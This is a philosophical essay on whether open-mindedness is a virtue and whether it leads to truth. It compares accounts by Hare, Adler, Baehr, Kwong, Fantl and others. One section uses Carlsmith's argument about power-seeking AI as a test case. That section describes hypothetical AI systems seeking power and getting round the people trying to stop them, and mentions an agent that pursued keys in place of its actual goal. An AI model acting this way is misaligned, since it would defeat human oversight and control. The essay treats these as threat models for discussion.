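# Is open-mindedness a virtue? Taking arguments seriously and changing one's mind on evidence

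## Arguments, evidence and belief: the terms of the question

Open-mindedness is the readiness to take seriously ideas other than one's own and, on many accounts, to change one's beliefs when good reasons support those ideas. Baehr (2011), in *The Structure of Open-Mindedness*, notes that it appears on nearly every list of intellectual virtues, the traits that make someone a good thinker or inquirer, but adds that it is far from clear what open-mindedness is. Much of the difficulty arises when a person hears an argument for a startling conclusion, finds no flaw in it, and has to decide whether to believe it.

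The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes such a situation in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory that redates large parts of Egyptian history by several centuries. It seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them they seemed devastating, but the replies to them convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds. No single argument settled the question for him, but he began reading other fringe authors and found nearly all of them convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and accepted the archaeology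 professors' view.

Whether that was a failure of open-mindedness or a sensible limit on it depends partly on some words that ordinary speech uses loosely.

### Argument, evidence, credence and virtue

In an argument, some statements (the premises) support another (the conclusion), strongly or weakly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls an argument valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In most arguments outside mathematics, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A prosecutor who reasons that the defendant's guilt best explains the facts may have a strong case and still be wrong. An argument also need not contain any new observation. Velikovsky, who was not an archaeologist, worked from texts that scholars already had.

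Evidence is any fact or observation that bears on whether a claim is true, such as a fingerprint, an archival document, or the result of an experiment. Philosophers have used the word much more broadly. Thomas Kelly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), reports one view on which a person's evidence is the stimulation of their sense organs and another on which it is everything they know. He remarks in the *Notes to Evidence* that "evidence" sounds more empirical than "reason to believe", so a purely philosophical consideration sounds more like a reason than like evidence.

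Genuine evidence can point to something false, and a person who follows it is then reasonable but mistaken. An argument can likewise support a false conclusion, however convincing it seems. Later evidence can also cancel earlier evidence. In Kelly's example, a man says his name is Fritz. If a credible witness says that he is really called Leopold, that is direct evidence against the name. If the man instead turns out to be a pathological liar, his word is no longer a reason to believe his name is Fritz, though we have learned nothing new about what his name is. Alexander's discovery about himself was like learning that the man is a liar. It meant that his being convinced of something was no longer a reason to think it true, though he had learned nothing new about the Bronze Age.

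A credence is a degree of confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a thing is so has a credence of 0.8 in it, to use the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The number is useful because changing one's mind need not mean switching sides. A person whom an argument takes from 0.02 to 0.1 still thinks the conclusion is probably false, yet has moved a long way, and may have reason to act differently. (Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, says how far a given piece of evidence should shift a credence.)

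The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* starts by describing intellectual virtues broadly, as whatever makes for an excellent thinker or promotes intellectual flourishing. Some philosophers include faculties such as sharp eyesight and a good memory. Others mean character traits that people cultivate, such as conscientiousness. Open-mindedness is one of these traits.

### Mill, Dewey and Hare

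John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of hearing the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he observes that everyone admits to being fallible but few people take precautions against it. Absolute princes trust their own opinions on nearly every subject, and other people place the same trust in whatever opinions everyone around them shares. Mill's remedy was to argue with real opponents. He held that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that, and should hear the other side from people who believe it. About fifty years later, the American philosopher John Dewey applied the subject to education. In *How We Think*, he preferred genuine ignorance to a stock of learned phrases, because ignorance tends to come with humility and curiosity, while the phrases coat the mind with a varnish that new ideas cannot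 get through. According to Hare's *Open-minded inquiry*, Dewey wanted people to combine a child's interest in new ideas with a determination to have their beliefs properly grounded.

William Hare, a philosopher of education at Dalhousie University in Canada, developed these ideas into a full defence of open-mindedness, which includes the book *Open-Mindedness and Education*, first published in 1979. An article from the same year, *Open-Mindedness as a Feature of the Educated Outlook*, describes open-mindedness as a willingness to look seriously at fresh evidence and new arguments, and a readiness to base one's beliefs on the best assessment one can make of them. It does not consist in holding any particular belief, since a teacher can indoctrinate a pupil into the right belief as easily as into the wrong one. Neutrality does not prove that someone is open-minded, because some people stay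 neutral out of laziness, and open-mindedness does not require doubt or ignorance. Hare argues that education requires open-mindedness. A person can set out to learn things without caring whether they are true, but it would be odd to set out to educate oneself in that spirit, and somebody who refuses to consider objections does not much care about truth. Hare says people need not listen to objections that they have reason to think false, because they can only have such a reason if they, or experts they have reason to trust, have already considered the objections. That exemption is larger than it looks, because almost everyone believes that some trustworthy person has dealt with the other side. Hare (2003), in *Is It Good to Be Open-Minded?*, answers the charges that the trait encourages credulity and discourages definite views.

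### Hearing an argument and moving on it

Hare's definition combines a disposition to take arguments seriously with a disposition to change one's credence in response. Philosophers disagree about whether open-mindedness requires both. People with both dispositions, either one alone, or neither are easy to find.

Immanuel Kant changed his mind after taking David Hume's arguments seriously. By his own account, Hume's work woke him from a "dogmatic slumber," and his later philosophy developed in response to it.

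Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slower one who has a head start, because each time the fast runner reaches the place where the slower one was, the slower one has gone a little further. Philosophers have studied this paradox for more than two thousand years while remaining quite sure that fast runners overtake slow ones. Hare sees nothing closed-minded in that. Open-mindedness here means being willing to find out how the paradox arises and how to resolve it, without entertaining the idea that Zeno might be correct.

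When Alexander finally sided with the archaeologists, he changed his mind without weighing their arguments. He took their word for it because he had decided that his own judgment of arguments in this field was worthless. A reader who believes a tabloid story on sight also skips the weighing, with much less excuse.

Some people do neither. Alexander now says he does not want to hear even a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think. He suggests that many doctors treat exciting new medical studies in much the same way. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies and then, almost immediately, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If that figure is even roughly right, doctors have some reason to ignore new studies.

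Credulity is the readiness to believe without adequate support, on somebody's word or on the strength of a clever argument. It is a fault in how people adjust their credence, and they can have it whether or not they listen to arguments. The tabloid reader doesn't listen to them, while the young Alexander listened attentively to everyone and agreed with each in turn. Dogmatism is the refusal or inability to engage seriously with alternatives to what one already believes, so it is a fault in how people consider arguments. Most dogmatists neither listen nor change their minds, but some sit politely through an argument for the sake of appearances, which Bertrand Russell called "good form". An onlooker may find it hard to tell them apart from the philosopher who takes Zeno's paradox seriously but still believes that things move.

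How firmly someone holds a belief does not show whether they are open-minded or dogmatic. Russell advised a correspondent to hold any point of view "with doubt", because doubt suggests an open mind. Hare replies that a scientist can be utterly convinced that a theory will survive a test and still run the test fairly. Whether the scientist is open-minded depends on what they would do if the theory failed. This seems right, but it makes dogmatism difficult to detect, since many beliefs never face such a clear test. Dogmatism is also difficult to detect in oneself, as Russell joked with the conjugation "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a fool."

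### Why arguments and evidence are hard to keep apart

An argument can justify a change of credence even when it supplies no new evidence. This bears on a puzzle that philosophers call the scandal of deduction. The conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises, so it is hard to see how the argument could be informative. But nobody notices everything that follows from what they believe. A concertgoer may know that the last train leaves at eleven and that the concert ends at a quarter past, without connecting the two. A friend who connects them adds no new fact, but the concertgoer should still plan another way home.

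Kelly has a weightier example. Long before Darwin, people knew that animals and plants have features that suit them to their surroundings, and many saw in this the work of an intelligent creator. Darwin then put forward another explanation. Kelly suggests that even if there had been no reason to prefer it, the old facts would have supported the belief in a designer less than before, simply because design was no longer the only explanation available. Darwin also brought many observations of his own, but the point does not depend on them, because an idea can itself change what the existing evidence supports.

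The other obstacle is that people's reactions to an argument are themselves facts, and so can be evidence. Kelly considers a hard case, in which a person has a correct mathematical proof and rightly sees that it is correct. Expert mathematicians then tell her that it contains a subtle flaw she lacks the training to detect. Arguably she should stop believing the theorem, though nothing is wrong with her proof. If expert opinion can count against a sound proof, it can also count in favour of an argument, so somebody who cannot follow the reasoning may still have grounds to change their mind. How far they should change it depends on whether the experts know the relevant subject and reached their views independently. Russell's rule of thumb, which Hare passes on to teachers, is that when the experts agree the opposite opinion cannot be certain, and when they disagree no opinion is certain. This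 rule excludes certainty but allows any degree of confidence short of it.

### The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Argument, evidence and authority are all tangled together in the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. A leading statement of the case for worry is that of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about the years up to 2070. With the two on power-seeking merged, they come to five:

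1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
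4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way, and the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.
5. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth premises rest on an idea known as instrumental convergence. Power, like money, helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire power and to get round anyone trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

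Each of Carlsmith's six premises assumes that the earlier ones hold, so a reader can assign a credence to each and multiply them. Someone who gives 0.8 to all six gets about 0.26, so a chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Carlsmith's own figure, which he called highly unstable, was about 0.05 in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 0.1.

People who reject the argument tend to accept this formulation of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the premises almost word for word from Carlsmith before attacking the support for them, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls this line of thought the most prominent reason for expecting catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad also lists other evidence a listener could consider. Eminent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have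 voiced serious concern. There are also small experiments. In one, an AI agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

The reasoning came before most of the observations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out instrumental convergence in 2012, and Carlsmith finished his report more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Someone who read the report then and found no flaw might have been like the young Alexander reading Velikovsky, or like a naturalist reading Darwin in 1859, and would have had trouble telling which.

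## What an open-minded person must be willing to do

Someone could have read Carlsmith's report in 2021, found no flaw in it, and thought about it for years without changing their credence. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is open-minded. On an engagement account, open-mindedness is a willingness to give unfamiliar or opposing ideas serious consideration, which this reader has clearly done. On a revision account, the reader must also be willing to lose some confidence if they can't find anything wrong with the argument. Most definitions lean towards engagement, but they differ a good deal over what it requires, largely because the philosophers who wrote them started from different examples.

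### Revising a particular belief

In the opening chapter of Trickett and Gilhooly's *Open-mindedness in Philosophy of Religion* (2019), the philosopher James Spiegel describes three baseball fans arguing about whether machines should call balls and strikes. Dan is against it and tells the others not to waste their time trying to convince him. Chris is for it because he is tired of bad calls deciding important games, but he listens to Dan's objections and asks what else he should read. Ian knows some of the arguments on each side and hasn't made up his mind.

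Dan is obviously closed-minded. Peter Gardner, a philosopher of education, thinks being open-minded about an issue means having thought about it without holding an opinion, so he would say that only Ian is open-minded. This has the awkward consequence that Ian stops being open-minded as soon as he reaches a conclusion, however fairly. Hare would pick Chris. *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness* (Khorasanee, 2024) quotes a 1985 version of Hare's definition, in which the open-minded person is willing to form and revise their views "as impartially and objectively as possible" in the light of the evidence and arguments they have.

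Wayne Riggs complained that open-mindedness on Hare's description "seems nothing short of rationality itself", and Kwong agrees in *Open-Mindedness as Engagement* (2015). Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), gives an example that separates open-mindedness from rationality. People often misjudge what a positive medical test means because they forget how rare the disease is (the base rate fallacy). Someone who makes this mistake because they missed the statistics class that covered it is reasoning badly with an open mind, while someone who makes it because they need to protect a belief they already had is closed-minded.

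That example counts against the view that open-mindedness is responding rationally to arguments. It counts less against Hare, who asks only for willingness, because the student who missed the class may have been willing. Riggs's objection is harder to answer, since a willingness to be impartial and objective would also cover carefulness and intellectual honesty, and people who ask someone to keep an open mind usually mean something narrower.

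### Knowing that one could be wrong

Hare's definition also runs into trouble with firm beliefs. The beliefs people feel surest of seem to be the ones they shouldn't doubt, and if they find they can doubt one, it can't have been very secure. The Oxford University Press blog post *The illegitimate open-mindedness of arithmetic* (2017) gives this puzzle as the reason some philosophers have stopped treating open-mindedness as an attitude to particular beliefs.

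Adler (2004) argues in *Reconciling Open-Mindedness and Belief* that open-mindedness is a "second-order" attitude, meaning one that a person has to their own beliefs in general. It is the recognition that any of those beliefs could be wrong, and it doesn't require them to believe any particular thing less firmly. He compares this to a widget factory whose process is so reliable that an inspector can fully believe of any given widget that it has no defects. A few widgets will still have defects, so the company checks one in every ten, and the inspector checks widget 30 while believing that it is fine. In the same way, a person can fully believe something and still listen to those who deny it.

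Fantl asks why the inspector is checking. If he is checking because the company told him to, his sense of fallibility has nothing to do with it. If he is checking in case widget 30 has a defect, he no longer fully believes that it has none. An inspector who kept that full belief and still checked in case of a defect would have to say something like "It's defect-free and I'd better check whether it's defect-free."

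This is a problem only for all-or-nothing belief. An inspector with a credence of 0.999 that widget 30 is fine can check it without inconsistency if checks are cheap and faulty widgets are expensive. But Adler also wanted the inspector to be able to say flatly that the widget is fine. Fantl says that people shouldn't follow a generally good policy when doing so wastes time. Adler can reply that the inspector believes the same thing about every widget, so if he skips the ones he fully believes are fine, he will skip them all and let the faulty ones through.

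Riggs accepted Adler's definition but thought that admitting one's fallibility could easily have no effect on how one acts. Kwong reports that Riggs added two habits, learning what one's own intellectual weaknesses are and then watching for signs of them. Someone who knows he stops listening when people take a certain tone with him can catch himself doing it and go back to what they said.

Other philosophers think that Adler has described a different virtue. In *Open-mindedness and Intellectual Humility*, Spiegel (2012) sides with Hare in treating open-mindedness as an attitude to particular beliefs, and calls the recognition of one's own fallibility intellectual humility. In a later chapter, Spiegel gives a good statistical reason for this humility. Everyone has opinions on thousands of questions, and intelligent, well-informed people disagree about most of them, so anyone is likely to be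 wrong about quite a few.

Fantl also thinks that Adler's trait is closer to humility than to open-mindedness, and argues that a person can have either without the other. Someone may grant that any of their beliefs could be false and yet refuse to change their mind about one of them, even when they can't answer the argument against it. Someone else may never think about their own fallibility but change their mind whenever they meet an argument they can't fault. The second person clearly seems to be the open-minded one. Humility may still explain why many people are open-minded, since remembering past mistakes makes it easier to listen to an objection.

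### Taking another standpoint seriously

Hare, Adler and Riggs mostly have in mind a person whose beliefs are under challenge. Baehr thinks that this leaves out two kinds of case. A judge about to hear the opening arguments in a trial may have no opinion about the dispute and no stake in its outcome, but she can still listen with an open mind or fail to. Baehr's other example is a school physics class that has covered Einstein's special theory of relativity and is about to start on the general theory. The students only have to follow Einstein's reasoning, not decide whether he was right, but to follow it they need to hold their ordinary ideas about space and time less firmly.

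Baehr's definition is meant to cover all of these people. An open-minded person is willing and, within limits, able to go beyond their starting standpoint to take a different one seriously. Spiegel applies this definition to the baseball fans and concludes that both Chris and Ian meet it, because Chris goes beyond his approval of the machines and Ian goes beyond his neutrality. The definition fits the judge less well, because it is a little strained to say that she goes beyond having no opinion.

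Requiring people to go beyond their own standpoint also brings back the puzzle about firm belief. If I have to distance myself from a belief before I can consider the alternative, it is hard to see how I could still fully hold that belief while I do so. Kwong argues that Baehr's and Riggs's accounts each succeed where the other fails. Baehr's doesn't explain how open-mindedness is compatible with strong belief. Riggs's doesn't fit the physics students, who can open their minds to general relativity without ever reflecting on their intellectual weaknesses.

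Kwong defines open-mindedness more simply, as a willingness to make room in one's thinking for novel ideas and to consider them seriously. The judge, the students and the firm believer can all do that. In one of his examples, a person from a privileged background tries to understand what life is like for members of an oppressed group. She can dismiss what they tell her as impossible or absurd, or she can take it seriously, and then she may notice that her assumptions about class had stopped her from seeing it.

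This definition depends too much on the word "serious". In *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue* (2020), Alsharif and Symons object that willingness to engage is only one thing open-minded people do, and that a good account should explain why they do it. They borrow the moral philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that virtues correct for ordinary human failings. Courage, for example, is a virtue only because people tend to run away from danger when they ought to stand firm. On their account, open-mindedness is the disposition to resist the bad effects of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

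They say the bias affects which evidence people pay attention to, how charitably they interpret it, and whose company they keep. It can also make them reason badly. A person who strongly associates Muslims with terrorism may think that terrorists are likely to be Muslims, that Ali is a Muslim, and that Ali is therefore likely to be a terrorist. Nobody makes the same mistake by concluding that Jack is a dentist because dentists are human and Jack is human.

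This account explains why people call someone open-minded about strangers or foreign customs as well as about theories, and it gives psychologists something to measure. But it seems to fit some cases badly. The physics students are struggling with common sense, and it would be a stretch to call that confirmation bias. The young Scott Alexander is a harder case, because Alsharif and Symons say that people who simply happen to be less prone to the bias have the virtue too. Alexander agreed with one fringe historian after another, with very little attachment to his earlier beliefs, so on this account he would seem to have been about as open-minded as a person can be.

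### Losing confidence when one has no answer

Khorasanee defines open-mindedness as refraining from screening out claims because of their conclusion or source, weighing their merits impartially, and then updating one's beliefs to match. This is clear enough for someone who has weighed an argument and knows how strong it is. It is less clear what someone should do if they know only that each step looks right and that they have no reply, which was Alexander's position with Velikovsky.

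Fantl's revision account addresses what an open-minded person must be willing to do. One of his main examples is a dispute over the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A conspiracy theorist points out that Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, and infers that three shots would have taken 6.9 seconds. The official account says Oswald fired three times in 5.6 seconds, so the theorist concludes that it must be false. The standard reply is that the clock starts with the first shot, so the three shots required only two intervals of 2.3 seconds, or 4.6 seconds in total, which is less than the 5.6 seconds Oswald had.

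Suppose the conspiracy theorist hears this and admits that it looks right and that he has no answer to it. He remains completely unconvinced, saying there must be something wrong with it somewhere, but insists that he is entirely open-minded. Fantl stipulates that the man has thought carefully, has no pride at stake and accepts that he is fallible. He would meet Adler's standard for open-mindedness, and arguably Kwong's. Yet there is something bizarre about his claim to be open-minded, and Fantl thinks that if he had promised beforehand to keep an open mind, he would have broken his promise.

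Fantl calls his account the Platonic conception, because characters in Plato's dialogues often insist that people must either refute an argument or accept it. It concerns a person's attitude to a single argument, and leaves aside their general character. A person is open-minded towards an argument if and only if:

1. no prejudice, fear, wish or similar influence disposes them to resist it;
2. they are not disposed to break the rules of good inquiry unreasonably in responding to it, for instance by investigating carelessly;
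3. they are willing to move significantly towards its conclusion if they spend significant time with it, find its steps compelling and cannot locate a flaw.

The third condition is the distinctive one. It requires a person who finds no flaw in an argument to adjust their confidence in its conclusion, but not necessarily to believe it. Fantl deliberately doesn't say how large the adjustment must be. Someone who does find a flaw can satisfy the condition without changing their confidence.

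Anyone unwilling to be moved by an argument under those conditions is closed-minded towards it, however long they are prepared to discuss it. This use of the word is wider than that of Heather Battaly, who applies it to people unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant options. It is also more neutral than most people's. Fantl thinks that gullible people are open-minded, and that someone who dismisses a trick proof that 1 = 0 is closed-minded and right to be. He also argues that people should be closed-minded towards some serious arguments. Someone who ignores an argument about the minimum wage because she is tired or depressed is neither open-minded nor closed-minded towards it.

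A person who believes that vaccines cause autism can pose a problem for this account. Suppose she is sincerely willing to lose confidence if she hears a counterargument she can't fault. She has heard dozens and lost no confidence, because she has found something wrong with each one. She meets the third condition, though hardly anyone would call her open-minded. Fantl answers that if she is good at finding flaws only in the other side's arguments, some self-serving influence must be at work, so she fails the first condition. That is probably true of most such people, but it need not be true of all. Someone who grew up among anti-vaccine campaigners could have learned many objections to the counterarguments, and no replies to those objections, without any wish to protect herself.

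### Ballantyne, Fantl and the student of Zeno

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, wonders whether Fantl asks for too much. He suggests that a person is open-minded as long as they are willing to keep thinking. This means trying to evaluate the argument, not just thinking about its premises, and being ready to return to it when they get new information or a new opportunity. Fantl's open-minded person has already decided what to do if they find no flaw in the argument. Ballantyne points out that they could be more open by being neither willing nor unwilling to change their mind.

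In his *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Fantl replies that many people keep thinking about arguments that will never persuade them. He imagines making the study of Zeno's arguments against motion his life's work. He might discuss at length where they go wrong and how best to formulate their premises, without any concern that they might be sound. Even if every step still seemed strong at the end of his life and he still couldn't find the mistake, he wouldn't be at all convinced. He says it would be absurd for such a person to call himself completely open-minded towards them.

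This student has given Zeno's paradox more consideration than almost anyone alive. If consideration is enough for open-mindedness, he is open-minded. Hare would presumably agree, since he saw nothing closed-minded in studying the paradox while remaining certain that things move. Kwong might disagree. According to Fantl, Kwong accepts that a person who fails to refute a counterargument may have to revise their position, so he may think that consideration is serious only if it could change the person's mind.

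The case does less damage to Ballantyne's view than it first appears to, because Ballantyne can agree that Fantl's student isn't open-minded. It shows that thinking about an argument for a long time isn't enough, but Ballantyne asked for thinking that evaluates the argument, by someone with no settled intention about whether to accept it. The student does have a settled intention, since he is looking for a mistake that he is sure is there.

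A student who really hasn't decided what she would do if she found no flaw in the argument might say that she would have to see. Fantl compares her to a man who, when asked whether he would rob a bank if the guard were unarmed and the vault open, says that it depends on how many customers there are and how much money is inside. That man is willing to rob a bank, and Fantl thinks the undecided student is, in the same sense, willing to lower her confidence.

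The comparison seems right as far as it goes. We call the man willing because he would do it in some circumstances, and the student counts as willing only if she would change her mind in some circumstances. If someone said "I'd have to see" about every argument for fifty years and never changed her mind, her friends could reasonably doubt that she had ever been open to it. So being willing to keep thinking isn't enough unless the thinking could change her mind.

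But the circumstances needn't be the ones Fantl specifies. Suppose she knows she is a poor judge of the subject, so she wouldn't lower her confidence just because she couldn't find the flaw, but she would if experts had also looked and failed. Fantl would have to call her closed-minded towards the argument. To me it sounds more natural to say that she is open-minded about the question but distrusts her own reactions, which is roughly where Alexander ended up on ancient history.

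Hare and Fantl disagree partly about what "open-minded" means. Hare wants it to be a term of praise, and nobody deserves blame for being sure that things move. Fantl objects that if he overheard someone say they wouldn't change their mind however good an argument seemed, he could call them closed-minded without knowing what the argument was. But some people would surely take the charge back on learning that it was Zeno's argument against motion. Fantl does allow for degrees of open-mindedness. A student of Zeno who came to think differently about infinity, but never doubted that things move, would be more open-minded than one whom the arguments didn't affect at all.

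### Reading the case for AI risk and staying put

People can keep the same credence after reading an argument for very different reasons. Suppose that Ruth and Omar each put the probability of the catastrophe in Carlsmith's report at 0.02, spend a month studying the report, and still put it at 0.02. Ruth finds the support for one of the six premises weak and gives that premise a credence of 0.06. She gives the other five 0.8 each, and the product is about 0.02. Omar finds all six compelling and gives each of them 0.8. He sees that they multiply to about 0.26 and can't find a flaw, but he is sure there must be one and refuses to change his estimate.

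| Account | Ruth, who rejects a premise | Omar, who has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Open-minded, if she would have revised her view for a better argument | Open-minded only if 0.02 is still his honest assessment of all the evidence |
| Adler | Open-minded, if she accepts that any of her beliefs could be wrong | The same |
| Riggs | As for Adler, if she also watches for her own bad habits of thought | The same |
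| Baehr | Open-minded, if she got beyond her usual outlook while reading | The same |
| Kwong | Open-minded | Open-minded, unless serious consideration includes readiness to revise |
| Alsharif and Symons | Open-minded, if she was as hard on reassuring arguments | Open-minded only if his refusal doesn't come from confirmation bias |
| Fantl | Open-minded, if she would have moved had she found no flaw | Closed-minded |
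| Ballantyne | Open-minded, if she will think again when something new comes up | Not open-minded, because he has settled against moving |

If Omar had started at 0.26, he could have stayed there without any of these philosophers objecting, since the argument's conclusion would have matched what he already thought. Ruth's position is less comfortable than it looks in the table. With six premises to choose from, she can easily find one to give a low probability. If she can always find a weak premise in an argument that AI is dangerous but never finds one in an argument that it is safe, she is a lot like the woman who had an answer to every study of vaccines.

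## Does open-mindedness lead to truth?

Ruth, who rejected one of Carlsmith's premises, could meet any philosopher's standard of open-mindedness and still be wrong about AI. People who call open-mindedness an intellectual virtue usually think it makes her more likely to be right, or at least shows that she cares about being right. These ideas correspond to the two standard tests of an intellectual virtue. Reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa hold that a trait is a virtue if it reliably produces true beliefs and keeps out false ones, much as sharpness is a virtue in a knife. Responsibilists such as James Montmarquet hold that a trait is a virtue if it expresses a motive something like a love of truth, even when bad luck leads the person into error.

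Carter and Gordon, in *Openmindedness and Truth* (2014), argue that open-mindedness does badly on the first test. They imagine a person with a set of beliefs about physics. She needs an open mind to get rid of them if most are false, but if most are true, dogmatism will protect them and an open mind only puts them at risk. When she forms new beliefs, the vice to avoid is credulity, but that too does no harm if everyone around her is honest and well informed. So whether open-mindedness helps her depends on what she already believes and whom she listens to. Carter and Gordon think that intellectual honesty and courage aren't conditional in this way. That is doubtful for courage, which presumably also helps people persist with hopeless projects such as perpetual motion machines, and Carter and Gordon allow in a footnote that courage may raise the same problem.

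A person who is right can still gain by listening. If her credence in a truth is 0.7, a good argument with an opponent may raise it. But the more of her opinions are already true, the less she stands to gain and the more she stands to lose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a woman has 100 opinions, 80 of them true. After hearing the other side on everything, she corrects half of her false opinions and abandons one in twenty of her true ones. She gains ten truths and loses four, which leaves her with 86. If 95 of her opinions had been true at the start, the same habits would have gained her two or three truths and lost her nearly five. She would break even if she started with about 91. So the more she gets right to begin with, the better she has to be at telling good objections from bad ones to come out ahead.

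### The rescues that Carter and Gordon reject

One response is to deny that open-mindedness is a virtue. Carter and Gordon call this fatalism and consider two arguments for it. One comes from Mark Alfano, who cites psychological findings that trivial circumstances affect how people think. For example, people are more likely to accept a written claim if it is easy to read. He doubts that many people have intellectual virtues that persist across situations. Carter and Gordon answer that a rare trait can still be valuable, as wisdom is, and that open-mindedness doesn't require near-perfect consistency. Even Ted Williams, arguably the best hitter in baseball history, had a lifetime average of .344, which means he got a hit in about a third of his at-bats.

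The other argument for fatalism starts from a student whom the philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe. In a sixteen-week introduction to philosophy, she becomes a Platonist, an empiricist, a sceptic, a Kantian and a utilitarian, among other things, as each view comes up. Some people would call her open-minded, and nobody should want to be like her. But her example shows only that people use the word "open-minded" for some bad habits as well as, perhaps, a good one.

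Baehr holds that taking another standpoint seriously is virtuous on a given occasion only if it is reasonable for the person to believe that doing so may help them reach the truth. That depends on how strong their grounds are for judging whether the challenged belief is true, how reliable they are on the subject, and how reliable the challenger is. A geologist has strong enough grounds on all three points to ignore a flat-earth pamphlet.

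The weakest part of Carter and Gordon's case is their objection that Baehr's condition leads to an infinite regress. They say that nobody can be open-minded about a belief while being dogmatic about those three matters, so the person must be open-minded about them too. This further open-mindedness is virtuous only if it is reasonable to think it would help, which depends on further grounds that the person must also be open-minded about, and so on forever. But a juror can keep an open mind about the defendant's guilt while taking it for granted that her hearing is good. Carter and Gordon reply that the regress needs only the first of the three, since being open-minded about a belief obviously requires being open-minded about that belief. But that requirement is a tautology that demands nothing more of anyone, so it doesn't start a regress. The real limitation of Baehr's condition is that it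 connects open-mindedness with what people reasonably expect to lead to truth, and reasonable expectations can be wrong.

The last defence of open-mindedness switches to the second test. Montmarquet observed that Aristotle, Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein seem roughly equal in intellectual virtue, although they differ enormously in how much they got right. If they shared a desire for truth, perhaps that desire makes open-mindedness a virtue, whatever it leads to. Carter and Gordon reply with the case of Victor, who wants to believe as many truths as he can and decides that the most practical way is to study everything that happened in Kuntsevo, Russia, between 1934 and 1954. He pursues every question about Kuntsevo with an open mind and collects a vast number of true beliefs, but he won't consider studying anything else. If love of truth were all that made open-mindedness good, Victor's would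 be beyond criticism, and Carter and Gordon think it clearly isn't.

Victor is very bad at judging what is worth knowing. It is harder to say whether this is a defect in his open-mindedness or his curiosity. A responsibilist could accept that a love of truth also needs some judgment.

Carter and Gordon conclude that virtuous open-mindedness has no interesting essential connection to truth, though it might still lead to truth most of the time. They think that anyone who wants to call it an intellectual virtue must accept that truth isn't the only basic intellectual good, and they suggest understanding and wisdom as other candidates.

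### Kwong, Madison and the joking Welsh teacher

Kwong (2017), in *Is open-mindedness conducive to truth?*, says that the critics have misdescribed the trait. Madison sets out Kwong's reasons in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?* (2019). According to Kwong, a genuinely open-minded person not only lets new ideas in but also watches for her own biases, weighs the evidence and judges when a view deserves a hearing, so she "is not at risk of losing her true beliefs". She also has no duty to reopen a belief that is well justified and free of bad habits of thought if she has no reason to think that questioning it would help.

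Kwong is right that the student who changed philosophies every week or so lacked something. But he includes good judgment in his definition of open-mindedness, and most of the benefit comes from that judgment. The woman with 100 opinions would lose no truths if she could always spot a bad objection, but including that ability in the definition doesn't make people any more likely to have it.

Madison accepts Kwong's fuller description of open-mindedness but still denies that the trait leads to truth. He imagines Alys, an open-minded woman who is learning Welsh and wonders whether any community outside Wales speaks it natively. Her teacher mischievously tells her that none does, except perhaps a few on the English border. In fact, there is a Welsh-speaking settlement in Patagonia. Alys has formed her belief sensibly and without prejudice, and she has no reason to question it, so she will remain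 wrong unless someone corrects her. Madison thinks Kwong has shown at most that open-mindedness leads to rational beliefs, which will be mostly true only in a friendly enough environment.

The case shows that an open mind can't help someone who never encounters evidence against a mistaken belief, but not that it does harm. If Alys ever meets a Welsh speaker from Patagonia, she will change her mind, whereas a dogmatic student might call him a liar.

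Madison uses Montmarquet's evil demon to construct a case where open-mindedness does harm. Galileo is curious, careful and open to objections, while his brother Schmalileo is lazy, gullible and dogmatic. Unknown to both, a demon makes Galileo's beliefs false and Schmalileo's true. Madison says it would be absurd to conclude that Schmalileo is the virtuous one, and concludes that a trait can be a virtue without leading to truth. Zagzebski had answered that we count traits as virtues only because we think they lead to truth, and that we would stop if we learned otherwise. Madison replies that this only concerns what people would believe about virtue. If someone learned on her deathbed that her careful habits had misled her all her life, it wouldn't follow that she had led a life of intellectual vice.

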